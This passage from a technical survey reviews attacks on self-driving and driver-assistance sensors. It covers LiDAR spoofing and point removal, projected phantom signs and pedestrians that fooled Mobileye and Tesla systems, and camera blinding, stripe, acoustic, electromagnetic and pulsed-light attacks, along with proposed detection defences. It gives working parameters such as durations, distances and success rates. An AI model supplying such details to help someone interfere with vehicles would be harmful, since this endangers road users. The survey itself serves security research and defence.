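A human drove the car in the high-speed runs, and the falsified data did not affect how it moved. Sato and colleagues tested the effect on driving separately, at a much lower speed. They used a PIXKIT, a small self-driving development vehicle, equipped with a VLP-32c LiDAR and controlled by Autoware. An inflatable car the size of an SUV stood in its path, 5 m from the spoofer.

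Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m before the inflatable car. Under high-frequency removal, it continued at up to 5 km/h and drove into it. At that speed the vehicle could have stopped in less than a metre, so Autoware must have failed to detect the obstacle, or to react to it, almost until contact. The mirror experiment with the traffic cone did not test whether the car would hit the obstacle, because nobody let it drive on.

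In another run, the researchers injected a false wall in front of the vehicle as it travelled at up to 15 km/h. The vehicle stopped and did not move while the attack continued.

The evidence for a collision at road speed combines two sets of tests. In the fast runs, a spoofer hid a pedestrian from a LiDAR approaching at 60 km/h. In the slow runs, one driving system hit an object hidden in this way. Nobody has shown both at once. The tests also used different sensors, one of which, the VLP-32c, has neither randomised timing nor fingerprinting. The slow runs took place at night, when sunlight could not interfere, and the researchers do not say how many times they repeated them.

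### How newer detectors respond

The road tests used only a few detectors, including PointPillars, a design from 2019. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors published between 2021 and 2026. It simulated both injection and removal on recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving data. Each recording lasts about 20 seconds and alternates between blocks of 32 normal scans and 32 attacked ones, with each block lasting about 3.2 seconds.

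To inject false cars, they copied the LiDAR points of real vehicles into other scenes, using between 100 and 1,000 points per vehicle. They calculated which objects would block the laser's view of others, so the false car hid whatever lay behind it. In some versions the false car kept a constant distance from the moving car carrying the LiDAR, and in others it stayed at a fixed place on the road, as if a roadside spoofer were creating it.

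The removal simulation deleted 90% to 100% of the points in a sector 10° to 60° wide, centred on a real vehicle. The deletion rate was based on Sato and colleagues' laboratory measurements of the AT128, and the probability that the attack would fire in a given scan came from the road tests. The real attack scatters points at random distances instead of deleting them, so a detector on the road would also have to deal with clutter that the simulation leaves out.

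Zhang and colleagues measured success by the overlap between the box the detector draws and the box around the false or real vehicle, calculated as the volume the boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. An injection succeeds if the overlap with the false vehicle is at least 0.7, and a removal succeeds if no detected box overlaps the real vehicle by that much. This threshold can understate the success of injections and overstate that of removals. A false car detected a metre out of place may not count, although the car under attack might still brake for it, and a detector that reports the hidden car in slightly the wrong place counts as having missed it. The removal figures also cover only the scans in which the attack fired.

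The table shows each detector's score on normal data and the attack success rates. The score, mean average precision, rises when a detector finds more objects and reports fewer false ones. The injection column covers attacks that add 500 to 1,000 points at a fixed place on the road.

| Detector | Scans used | Score on normal data | Injection | Removal, 20° | Removal, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
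| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors with better scores on normal data resist removal better but are more likely to report false objects. Ranking the detectors by their resistance to each attack produced nearly opposite orders (R² = 0.87). The better detectors' advantage against removal appeared in the 60° sector, where about a tenth of the points survived. In the 20° sector, where the simulation deleted every point, almost every attack that fired succeeded.

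Ordinary testing would not reveal the weakness to injection. MSF-8f accepted more than half of the false vehicles in the hardest test, yet its overall score fell only from 74.4 to 74.1, because the score averages over all the objects in the data. A simple confidence threshold would not filter out all the false vehicles either, because for most detectors at least a fifth of the false vehicles reported had confidence above 0.7.

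The paper traces the weakness to a common training technique called ground-truth sampling. Developers copy objects from one scene and paste them into others to give the detector more examples, often without checking whether a real LiDAR could have seen the object there. Injection attacks insert objects in much the same way, so a detector trained on these scenes may treat an injected car as normal.

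The researchers also considered whether memory was to blame, since a false object in a detector's history might influence later results. To separate the two explanations, they added a memory module to PHiM that predicts which areas should be occupied and compares this with the incoming data before detection. It works within a single scan, so errors cannot build up from one scan to the next. With the module, removal in the 60° sector succeeded 82% of the time instead of 87%, but injection succeeded more often in five of six settings. The researchers interpret these results as support for the training explanation.

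That evidence is indirect, because they did not run the obvious test of training a detector without pasted objects. The results in their table also seem to track the number of scans a detector uses more closely than its score on normal data. DSVT scores almost as well on normal data as the best multi-scan detectors, but under attack it performs like the other single-scan ones. Combining scans could produce both effects, because it adds up the few surviving points of a hidden car and also the points of a false one.

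Detectors that combine several LiDAR scans can still lose an obstacle they have just detected. CenterPoint-4f, which combines four scans, lost the target in about 47% of cases after one attacked scan and in about 90% once all four were affected. The figure dropped to about 15% as soon as one normal scan arrived. The newest scan has the most influence, so these detectors recover quickly after an attack but offer little protection against losing a real obstacle during one.

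The success rates come entirely from simulation, and Zhang and colleagues say that tests with real spoofing hardware are still needed to confirm the ranking.

### Detecting the attack and recovering the scene

The gap check that works against displaced points does little against high-frequency removal, which fills the sector with scattered points. That scatter is distinctive, and Sato and colleagues suggest measuring how random the points are and slowing the car when the result looks suspicious, but they tested neither idea. According to Yoshida and colleagues, a detection method that Suzuki and colleagues published in 2025 recognises such attacks at least 90% of the time at cruising speed.

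An alarm indicates that part of the car's data is unreliable, but not what is there. Standard filters that delete isolated points remove some of the clutter but don't bring back the missing object. Yoshida and colleagues tried to recover it from the full waveform, a record of how the light intensity changes throughout the receive window. A LiDAR makes this record before it determines a distance, and normally throws it away. Under high-frequency removal, the waveform still contains the real echo as a smaller peak among the attacker's larger ones.

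Many modern LiDARs have several receivers that work at the same time and face slightly different directions. The spoofer's beam is wider than the sensor, so all the receivers register the same pattern of attack pulses. Their real echoes differ because each comes from a different surface. PULSAR-Net is a neural network trained to label the parts of the waveform that belong to the attack. The software removes those parts and uses the strongest remaining peak to calculate the distance.

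In simulated attacks, with five receivers together, the network restored 86% of the points in the nuScenes dataset and 90% in KITTI to within 0.5 m of their true position. Without a defence, about 3% were that accurate. Subtracting the receivers' average signal instead restored 38% and 30%. With only one receiver, the network restored 68% of the nuScenes points, but detectors found almost no objects in the result.

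The researchers had trained the network only on simulated data. They then tested it on a production-ready LiDAR with 96 simultaneous receivers, which they had developed with a manufacturer. High-frequency removal made nearly all vehicles undetectable. After reconstruction, the best of three detectors found 92% of the hidden vehicles in static scenes and 73% in driving scenes, where vehicles moved at up to 30.5 km/h.

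About a quarter of the vehicles in the driving scenes stayed hidden after reconstruction. The reconstruction may also create objects that do not exist. The researchers did not analyse how often this happens while driving, and they had no attack-free recordings of the same drives for comparison. They used the ordinary high-frequency attack in these physical tests and tested the network against stronger attacks only in simulation.

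The method also assumes that manufacturers make the full waveform available and that the attacker cannot send different pulses to different receivers. Yoshida and colleagues consider the second assumption safe, because sending different pulses would take several very narrow beams, all aimed precisely at a moving sensor. The method cannot recover an obstacle hidden by a mirror, because the waveform then contains no echo from that obstacle.

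## Projected and displayed images taken for real objects

A phantom is a projected or displayed image that a machine takes for a real object, such as a flat picture of a person projected onto a road at night. The camera measures the image correctly, but the machine's state estimate is false because it treats the picture as a real person. This differs from the LiDAR attacks described so far, which all falsify a measurement.

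A LiDAR can reject pulses that lack its own fingerprint, but a camera cannot reject all light from lamps and screens, because traffic lights and electronic speed signs also emit light. A defence against phantoms therefore has to act on how the system interprets the image, or use another sensor that measures depth.

Phantoms also differ from printed patterns designed to fool a recognition model. Such a pattern usually looks harmless or meaningless to a person, and designing one often requires knowledge of the model. A phantom is an ordinary picture of the thing it imitates, with the outline and features that the detector was trained to recognize, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the detector works.

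*Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used a projector to cast a computed pattern onto a one-tenth-scale car, but the pattern was not a picture of anything, so it was not a phantom. Phantoms can also be printed. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), Nassi, Shams and colleagues changed a number in a lottery advertisement from 35 to 30 and attached the advertisement to the back of a car. A driver-assistance camera in the car behind detected a speed limit of 30 km/h. In another run, it mistook the number 50, already in the original advertisement, for a 50 km/h sign, an error that an advertiser could cause by accident.

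### Projected speed limits

The camera belonged to a Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on device that warns the driver but cannot steer or brake. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel had first deceived this device three years earlier. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) projected speed-limit signs onto a white screen and drove a car towards it at about 25 km/h. The Mobileye accepted signs in the wrong colours, including black and white, but rejected all seven wrong shapes they tried. It also accepted some speed limits that no real sign shows, reading 71 as 70 and 88 as 80, but 43 and 200 had no effect.

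A projected sign had to appear for only 100 ms. Shorter projections failed, probably because of the camera's frame rate. The researchers made 20 drives in each hour of the day and found that the attack could work at any hour but worked best in the evening and at night. According to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, the brightest conditions in the researchers' published results were roughly those of a cloudy noon.

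The researchers then used a drone to project a 90 km/h sign onto a building beside a street with a 30 km/h limit. The Mobileye reported the limit to the driver as 90 km/h. In the 2022 study, it even recognized signs projected onto the leaves of a tree.

The car did nothing because the Mobileye only informs the driver. But a rule checker that took its speed limit from this device would wrongly permit 90 km/h on a 30 km/h street, even if the state estimate placed every obstacle correctly.

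### Tests on a Tesla

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) extended the work to Tesla's Model X, whose Autopilot can steer, accelerate and brake in response to what the car detects, though a driver has to supervise it. They tested the Model X with hardware versions 2.5 and 3, and tested the Mobileye again. The Model X also had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which should have detected a solid object where the phantom appeared.

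In the first test, the researchers projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove the hardware 2.5 car towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The car showed a pedestrian on its dashboard and braked automatically to 14 mph (23 km/h). Wired's account, republished by Cyber@BGU as *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, describes the car as stopping, but the researchers' figures show only that it slowed.

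They also projected lane markings that veered to the other side of the road. According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* (2020), the Tesla followed them towards the oncoming lane. The driver then braked and took over, according to an Ars Technica article that Cyber@BGU republished as *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*.

To find out how long a phantom had to last, the researchers projected stop signs onto a screen 2 m in front of the Tesla for between 41 ms and 1 s. They varied when the sign appeared and counted how often the car detected it. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 ms, though a shorter image might still succeed some of the time.

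In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues describe placing a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road to stand in for a digital billboard. It played a McDonald's advertisement in which a stop sign appeared in the upper left corner for 500 ms. A Model X with hardware 3, driving towards the screen on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road. The researchers report this as a demonstration and give no success rate. The same technique made the Mobileye issue false notifications.

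| System | Phantom | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye 630 PRO (2019) | Projected speed-limit sign | 100 ms | False speed limit shown to driver |
| Mobileye 630 (2020) | Road sign | About 125 ms | False notification |
| Tesla Model X | Projected stop sign | More than 416 ms | Detected every time |
| Tesla Model X, hardware 3 | Stop sign in an advertisement | 500 ms | Car stopped |

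The last row differs from the researchers' own project page, *Phantom of the ADAS* by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, which gives 125 ms for the Tesla billboard test. That figure probably belongs to the Mobileye. Wired gives an eighth of a second (125 ms) for the Mobileye and 0.42 s for the Tesla, and Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* gives nearly the same figures.

At 60 km/h, a car covers about 2 m in 125 ms and 7 m in 416 ms. Software could require an object to stay visible for longer before the car reacts, but this would also delay the reaction to real objects and would not stop an attacker who left the image in place.

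Threatpost reported in February 2020 that Tesla's stop-sign recognition was still experimental and that the researchers had changed the car's configuration to use it. They therefore left the stop-sign demonstration out of the first version of their paper. Tesla declined to comment on a modified car, and the researchers replied that the modification had not affected the braking or lane tests. *Demo* mentions no such change for the later billboard test.

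### A flaw or a cautious choice

When the Tesla's camera indicated an obstacle but its depth sensors did not, the car relied on the camera. The researchers inferred from this behaviour that the car was probably following a "better safe than sorry" policy. There is a good argument for designing a car that way.

Suppose the camera reports a pedestrian that the radar does not confirm. Let p be the probability that the pedestrian is real, C_m the cost of failing to brake for a real person, and C_b the cost of braking for an image. Braking has the lower expected cost when p C_m > (1 − p) C_b, which is the same as

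p > C_b / (C_b + C_m).

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability that a person is there is above about 0.1%. A system that ignores every object its camera detects but its other sensors miss "will probably have some accidents", Ben Nassi told Wired. Ars Technica, which didn't entirely accept the researchers' account of the danger, wrote that the Tesla had mostly responded "pretty reasonably and well".

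An attacker can undermine this calculation. Few camera detections in ordinary traffic come from projectors, so an estimate of p from normal driving will be too high for a road where someone is projecting images. The attacker can also choose a moment when C_b is high, such as when a lorry is following closely.

The argument also covers only errors on the side of caution, such as braking for a projected pedestrian or perhaps stopping for a stop sign on a billboard. It does not justify raising the speed limit from 30 to 90 km/h because of a picture on a wall, or following projected lines towards oncoming traffic.

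In a 2019 conference call with Ars Technica, Mobileye executives denied that the experiment had revealed any flaw, because the system had detected an image of a street sign and accepted it. They also objected to the word "spoofing", which they reserved for inputs that a human would not be expected to recognise as an attack. They considered this level of image recognition sufficient for a semi-autonomous vehicle too, because conflicting inputs such as GPS would limit the effect of a false sign. That protection depends on an accurate location for the car, and Nassi and colleagues point out that an attacker could falsify its GPS position too.

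Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot is meant for an attentive person with their hands on the wheel, a defence that does not apply to driverless cars. Yisroel Mirsky, a member of the team, answered that people do not use Autopilot as Tesla intends. Ars Technica cited a 2019 survey in which nearly half of the drivers thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel while Autopilot was on.

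The researchers call phantoms a "fundamental flaw" of models not trained to distinguish real objects from fake ones. This is compatible with the cautious-design argument, because even if a detector has the weakness that it cannot tell a picture from a person, braking may still be the right response for a car that has to rely on it. Better information about p would let the car brake less often for images without missing more people.

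LiDAR is one source of such information. Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect for autonomous vehicles at the robotaxi company Cruise, told Wired that the attacks would not have worked on most truly autonomous cars, because changing the image on a billboard does not change the distances a LiDAR measures. The researchers had not tested any car with LiDAR. Miller's point is strongest for a projected pedestrian, since the LiDAR would detect only flat road. It is weaker for signs, because a real sign is also flat and the LiDAR would detect a solid surface at the billboard.

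### Telling a phantom from an object

Nassi and colleagues also proposed a defence that needs only the camera. When a detector reports a road sign, their system, GhostBusters, passes the image to four small neural networks, each of which judges one aspect:

- **Context:** This network sees the surroundings with the sign masked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- **Surface:** This one sees the sign itself in colour, and looks for unlikely textures such as bricks or leaves.
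- **Light:** A projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one, so this network examines brightness.
- **Depth:** This network examines how the image shifts between frames. As the car moves, near objects shift faster than distant ones, but everything in a flat picture shifts together with the surface behind it.

A fifth network combines their intermediate results and decides whether the sign is real. The researchers trained the system on images from night drives through a city and from drives past phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. In tests, it caught 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real signs. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. When the researchers added GhostBusters to seven existing sign detectors, the average attack success rate fell from about 90% to less than 1%.

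Those tests used 5,108 images, too few to rule out that the system wrongly rejects as many as one real sign in 1,700. Such an error could make a car ignore a real stop sign. All the phantoms were projections, so the result does not directly cover a sign on a lit screen, like the one that stopped the Tesla. The result also does not cover pedestrians, although the depth network should be more useful for them because a real person is not flat.

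An attacker who knows about GhostBusters could adapt the image to it. The researchers tried eight methods of computing deceptive images, all of which assume full knowledge of the networks. On average, the combined system was more than 50% more accurate than any single network. The researchers argue that the constraints imposed by the four tests conflict. An attacker needs a smooth surface in a place where a sign would make sense, and has little control over how sunlight or headlights fall on it. The depth test helps least against fake signs, for the same reason that LiDAR does.

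A solid counterfeit sign in a sensible place could pass all four tests. *MobilBye* proposed a remedy that would also cover this case, in which every real sign would carry a machine-readable code containing a digital signature and the sign's coordinates. A car would reject a sign if the signature was missing or invalid, or if the coordinates did not match the car's position, so this check also depends on correct satellite navigation.

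### Evidence since 2020

Later experiments have used small research vehicles or simulators. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, projected false lane lines in front of small cars that steered with a single camera at 1–2 m/s. The cars steered well off their normal course, but processing time and frame rate stayed close to normal, so a monitor that checks for unusual computing load would miss the attack. The cars had no second sensor to check the camera against.

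*PHANTOM* (2025) tested anamorphic images, which look three-dimensional from one viewpoint, in the CARLA simulator rather than on a physical car. In sunny and cloudy conditions, the attack succeeded every time once the car was within 7–8 m. In the evening and at night, it succeeded 50–100% of the time within 4–7 m. The cars travelled at 20 to 50 mph. Even at 20 mph, the car in the earlier example needs about 10 m to stop, so an illusion that takes effect at 8 m leaves no room for a gentle response.

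The closest test on a recent production car used an image that could make software overlook a solid obstacle, whereas a phantom makes it report one that is not there. In March 2025, the YouTuber Kyle Paul drove two Teslas towards a wall printed to look like the road continuing ahead. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) identifies the cars as a 2022 Model Y and a 2025 Cybertruck. According to Dnistran (2025), in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall*, the Model Y, with hardware 3, never detected the wall, and Paul had to brake each time. The Cybertruck, with hardware 4 and newer software, stopped by itself in every run.

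Paul's test was informal, and he changed the vehicle, the cameras and the software all at once, so it cannot show which change made the difference. The Cybertruck, using only cameras, evidently detected a flat surface despite the picture on it, but this does not show whether it would brake for a pedestrian projected onto an empty road. No reliable test of phantoms on a car sold since 2023 appears to have been published. The 2020 results therefore describe only the Model X and the Mobileye 630 with the software they ran at the time.

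## Blinding and other direct interference with cameras

A phantom causes the software to misinterpret an image that the camera captured correctly. Light, sound and radio waves can instead interfere with the camera itself, so that the image no longer matches the scene. The resulting error depends on which stage of image formation the interference affects.

### How a camera forms an image

An image sensor is a grid of photodiodes, which build up electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches them. The time they spend collecting light is called the exposure. In a colour camera, each photodiode sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour, so software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. Automatic controls shorten the exposure in bright scenes and lengthen it in dark ones. They also adjust the gain, which is how much the camera amplifies the signal.

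Many sensors expose and read out the rows of an image one after another, so the bottom of the picture shows the scene slightly later than the top. The sensor sends the rows to a processor, which reconstructs the colour image. Some cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). Some have a stabiliser, which uses small motion sensors to detect shaking and compensates for it. A stereo camera takes two images from slightly different positions and compares them to calculate distances.

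| Stage | Interference | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Strong light | White areas, with everything else too dark |
| Row-by-row readout | Timed flashes | Stripes and false colours |
| Stabilisation | Sound | Blur |
| Transmission to the processor | Electromagnetic waves | Noise and coloured strips |
| Merging of exposures | Pulsed light | Darkening, glare or lost contrast |
| Stereo comparison | Light shining into the lenses | False distances |

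### Strong light

A photodiode can hold only a limited charge. Once it is saturated, more light doesn't change its output, and the pixel stays white. The camera's automatic controls then reduce exposure and gain, which darkens the rest of the image and can hide a pedestrian beside a bright lamp. The camera is blinded if the image is still too bright when these controls reach their limit.

Petit and colleagues, who relayed LiDAR pulses in the same study, also tested a Mobileye C2-270, a driver-assistance camera that warns of collisions. They shone lights at it from 50 to 200 cm away, in a dark room and a lit one. They measured the effect by scoring how closely the distribution of pixel brightness with the attack light on matched the distribution with it off. A score of 1 means no change, and a score near 0 means almost no resemblance.

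With a white LED at full power, the score in the dark room was 0.11 at 50 cm and 0.32 at 200 cm. In the lit room, it was 0.40 at 50 cm and 0.93 at 200 cm, so ordinary lighting almost cancelled the LED's effect at the longer distance. With a low-power visible laser, the score was 0.15, and the researchers found that neither distance nor room lighting mattered.

Infrared light disturbed the image in this experiment but did not fully blind the camera. Stottelaar's thesis on the same experiments, *Practical cyber-attacks on autonomous vehicles* (2015), came to the same conclusion. However, an attacker can hide an object without fully blinding the camera. Petit and colleagues report that the Mobileye no longer recognised a vehicle with several LEDs mounted on it.

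The researchers then switched each light on suddenly and timed how long the image stayed disturbed. The table gives the range across the four distances, leaving out one infrared test for which they recorded no blinding time.

| Light | Dark room | Lit room |
|---|---|---|
| White LED | 0.43–1.67 s | 0.37–0.73 s |
| Single infrared LED | 2.97–4.67 s | 1.67–5.50 s |
| Infrared LED array | 1.67–5.47 s | 1.33–6.00 s |
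| Visible laser (50 and 100 cm only) | No recovery | No recovery |

The longer times include more than the camera's recovery. In the one infrared test that the paper describes in detail, the image was disturbed for 5.3 s, but the light was on for about 5 s of that, and the camera recovered 0.3 s after it went off. Even a short disturbance can matter on the road, since a car at 60 km/h travels 28 m in 1.67 s, which is about the full stopping distance in the earlier example.

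Petit and colleagues tested the effect on collision warnings by placing the Mobileye in front of a tablet playing dashboard footage and feeding it a simulated speed of 130 km/h. With the laser on, the Mobileye no longer detected the vehicle ahead and its display went blank.

All these experiments took place indoors with a stationary camera. The laser beam was only about 1.5 mm wide at 50 cm and the lens about 5 mm, so an attacker would struggle to keep the beam on a moving car's camera. The beam would also miss a second camera with an overlapping view. Wider beams reduce this protection. In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025) list a 2016 study by Chen Yan, Wenyuan Xu and Jianhao Liu as further evidence that strong light can temporarily blind a camera.

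### When blinding creates a false state

Blinding is jamming rather than spoofing, but it can still lead to a false state estimate, depending on how the software treats missing information. An object detector typically produces a list of the objects it has found. If it finds nothing in a saturated image, the list is empty, just as it would be for an empty road. A rule checker that treats an empty list as a clear road will then wrongly grant permission.

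Suppose there is a 1% chance of an obstacle ahead, and a working camera misses 1% of obstacles. If the camera reports nothing, the chance of an obstacle drops to about 0.01%. A blinded camera reports nothing whether or not there is an obstacle, so the chance stays at 1%, a hundred times higher. The software will underestimate the danger unless it can tell that the camera is blinded.

A safer design distinguishes "free" from "unknown" and slows the car when the space ahead is unknown. An attacker could still slow the car unnecessarily, but blinding alone would no longer make the road appear clear, provided the software recognises it. Software can easily flag an image that is entirely white, but glare that hides one pedestrian in an otherwise normal image is harder to detect.

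In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) tried to detect blinding from the behaviour of a small research car. They shone a wide-beam laser at its depth camera, using the method from the 2016 study, and trained seven kinds of classifier to tell attacked data from normal data. The best classifier detected 89% of the attacked samples, and 80% of its alarms were correct.

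Those figures come from a dataset in which about half the samples were attacked. They imply that the classifier flagged about 22% of normal samples, so on ordinary roads, where attacks are rare, almost every alarm would be false. In another test, which contained more than three times as many attacked samples as normal ones, the same type of classifier missed no attacks and flagged only 4% of normal samples. Tsai and colleagues do not explain the improvement. They also built a backup system that takes over when the main software fails, but report testing it only against software tampering.

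### Stripes, blur and false depth

Because many cameras read out their rows in sequence, a brief flash affects only the rows that are collecting light at that moment. If the flash lasts τ, each row's exposure lasts T, and successive rows start a time t apart, the number of affected rows is about

N = (τ + T)/t.

For example, suppose a camera has 1,000 rows that start 20 microseconds apart. With an exposure of 1 ms, a 1 ms flash affects about 100 rows and creates a stripe covering a tenth of the image. With an exposure of 20 ms, which is more likely at night, the same flash affects every row and leaves no distinct stripe.

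A coloured stripe across a traffic light can change the colour the software assigns to the light. Liao and colleagues cite *Rolling Colors* (2022), in which a laser aimed at the camera controlled a traffic light's apparent colour. A false green could make a rule checker allow the car to cross when it should stop, while a false red would make it wrongly veto the crossing. LiDAR and radar offer little help because neither measures the colour of a lamp.

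Sound can blur a camera's image by disrupting its stabiliser. Certain sounds make the stabiliser's motion sensors register shaking, and the stabiliser then compensates for movement that is not happening. *Poltergeist* (2021) introduced this attack on cameras used for object detection. According to Liao and colleagues, it blurs images and severely degrades detection. The motion sensors in a drone's flight controls have a related weakness.

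The blur is roughly fωT pixels long, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, ω the false rotation rate in radians per second, and T the exposure time in seconds. With f = 1,000, a false rotation of 0.5 radians per second and an exposure of 20 ms, the image smears by 10 pixels. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 50 m away is also 10 pixels wide in that image. A shorter exposure reduces the blur, and the attack does not work on a camera without a stabiliser.

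A stereo camera measures distance from the shift between its two images. An object at distance Z appears shifted by d pixels, with

Z = fB/d,

where B is the spacing between the lenses. If f = 700 and B = 12 cm, a shift of 14 pixels means 6 m, and a shift of 28 pixels means 3 m. Light shining into the lenses can leave bright spots in both images. If the software matches two spots that do not come from the same real point, it calculates a distance at which nothing stands.

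DoubleStar, an attack published in 2022, used light to create false depth of this kind in a drone's stereo cameras. This is injection rather than blinding, because the cameras detect an obstacle that does not exist. Stereo cameras can normally detect that a projected phantom is flat, but DoubleStar bypasses this defence by falsifying the depth measurement itself.

### Electromagnetic interference

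The conductors between an image sensor and its processor can act as antennas. An electromagnetic signal induces voltages in them, which can corrupt individual pixels or destroy whole rows during transmission. Colour filters are usually arranged so that rows of red and green pixels alternate with rows of green and blue ones. When a row is lost, the processor may use the next row in its place and so treat green values as red or blue. This produces a strip of false colour across the image.

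Liao and colleagues simulated these strips by replacing the values in affected rows with values from the row below. To check the method, they compared the simulated images with photographs taken under real interference, using the same 100 scenes and the same number and position of strips. The loss in detection performance did not differ significantly between the simulated and real images, though this does not prove they are equivalent.

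They then added strips to images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. The table shows the clear-weather scores of YOLOP, one of three models they tested.

| Strips per image | Object detection | Marking the drivable area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 0.913 |
| 1–6 | 0.648 | 0.898 |
| 7–12 | 0.438 | 0.856 |
| 13–20 | 0.255 | 0.807 |

YOLOP's object detection score fell by two-thirds, but its score for marking the road fell by only about a tenth. A car could therefore still estimate fairly well where the road is while missing many of the vehicles on it. On highways, the detection score fell further, from 0.742 to 0.212. These tests used single images, so they do not show how tracking software or a moving car would respond.

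An attacker has to get enough of the signal into the camera's wiring. Liao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a credit-card-sized device hidden close to a car's camera could do this while the car was operating. Attacking from farther away requires much more power.

*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect electromagnetic interference without extra hardware. Many image sensors have a few columns of pixels behind an opaque shield, which the camera uses to measure its own noise level. The readings from these pixels should stay low and steady whatever the scene, but electromagnetic waves can disturb them because the shield blocks only light and the interference acts on the readout circuits.

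The detector raises an alarm when the shielded pixels vary too much. Their standard deviation averaged 1.5 without an attack and 40.4 during one. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.980 to 0.996 across four sensor models. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The check took 0.135 ms per image on a small computer.

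The researchers ran these tests in a laboratory with the antenna 5 to 20 cm from the sensor. At 20 cm, the interference produced no visible strips, and the detector could not distinguish it from normal noise. Most commercial sensors do not let users read the shielded pixels, so the researchers covered ordinary pixels with opaque material. A commercial version of the detector would need the sensor manufacturer's cooperation to read the shielded pixels.

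Zhang and colleagues also calculate that an attacker would have almost no chance of avoiding detection for a full second. For one sensor, the detector missed 2.7% of attacked images, so the probability of missing 30 in a row would be 0.027³⁰. This assumes the misses are independent, but a steady, weak signal that escapes detection once will probably escape again. The detector also had a 2.7% false alarm rate for that sensor, which means nearly one false alarm every second at 30 images per second. The researchers suggest comparing several images before raising an alarm. The method would not normally detect blinding or timed flashes, because the shield keeps that light away from the pixels the method monitors.

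### Pulsed light and merged exposures

HDR cameras merge several exposures and rely on the light staying about the same while they take them. The flicker of LED lamps can already cause errors in the merged images. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) exploited this weakness with an attack called FLASH, which uses pulsed light that reaches some exposures more than others. The attacker does not need to know how the camera merges its exposures or to synchronise the pulses exactly with it.

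In a simple model, exposure j records I_j = T_j E, where T_j is its length and E the brightness of the scene at that point. The camera estimates E by dividing each recorded value by its exposure length and taking a weighted average. If the pulse adds brightness F to exposure k, the estimate becomes

E + w_k F / Σw_j,

where w_j is the weight of exposure j. With three equally weighted exposures, a pulse that adds nine times the scene's brightness to one of them makes the estimate four times too high. The camera may then darken the whole picture to compensate. Alternatively, it may discard the affected exposure as saturated and keep only shorter ones, which contain too little light to show dark areas. In both cases, extra light can make the final image darker.

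The researchers tested eight camera platforms. They tested seven indoors, with the light 2 m away, and compared FLASH with two controls: a steady light of matched brightness and a light that flashed at random frequencies. The table shows the share of frames that were at least 80% darker under FLASH than under each control.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing | Main response |
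|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% | Intermittent darkening |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | Whole image darkened |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% | Darkening in some frames |
| Raspberry Pi HQ (no merging) | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | Brightening |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | Mostly brightening |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | Local loss of contrast |

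The Wyze security camera gives the clearest evidence that the pulse timing matters. Its median image brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light and 81.5 under random flashing, but only 9.0 under FLASH. In all ten FLASH trials, the camera switched on its own spotlight or infrared lighting, as if the scene were too dark. It never did so in the ten trials with steady light or the ten with random flashing.

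The evidence that merging causes the effect is less direct, because the researchers could not inspect the cameras' internal processing. The Raspberry Pi HQ did not merge exposures of different lengths, yet 27% to 30% of its frames darkened by at least half. Pulsed light must therefore disturb cameras in other ways too. Domeke and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the more extreme darkening, which was most common on the iPhone and the Wyze.

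Distance and background light weakened the attack. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness fell from 60.6 units at 2 m to 12.6 at 8 m. In simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 m, and extreme darkening occurred only at night.

The eighth platform was a comma 3X, a device that runs the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The researchers tested it outdoors in a parked car, with the light 3 m directly in front of the camera. In 23 of 100 frames, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker than without the attack. In the worst frame, the contrast between the cone and its background fell by 90.8%.

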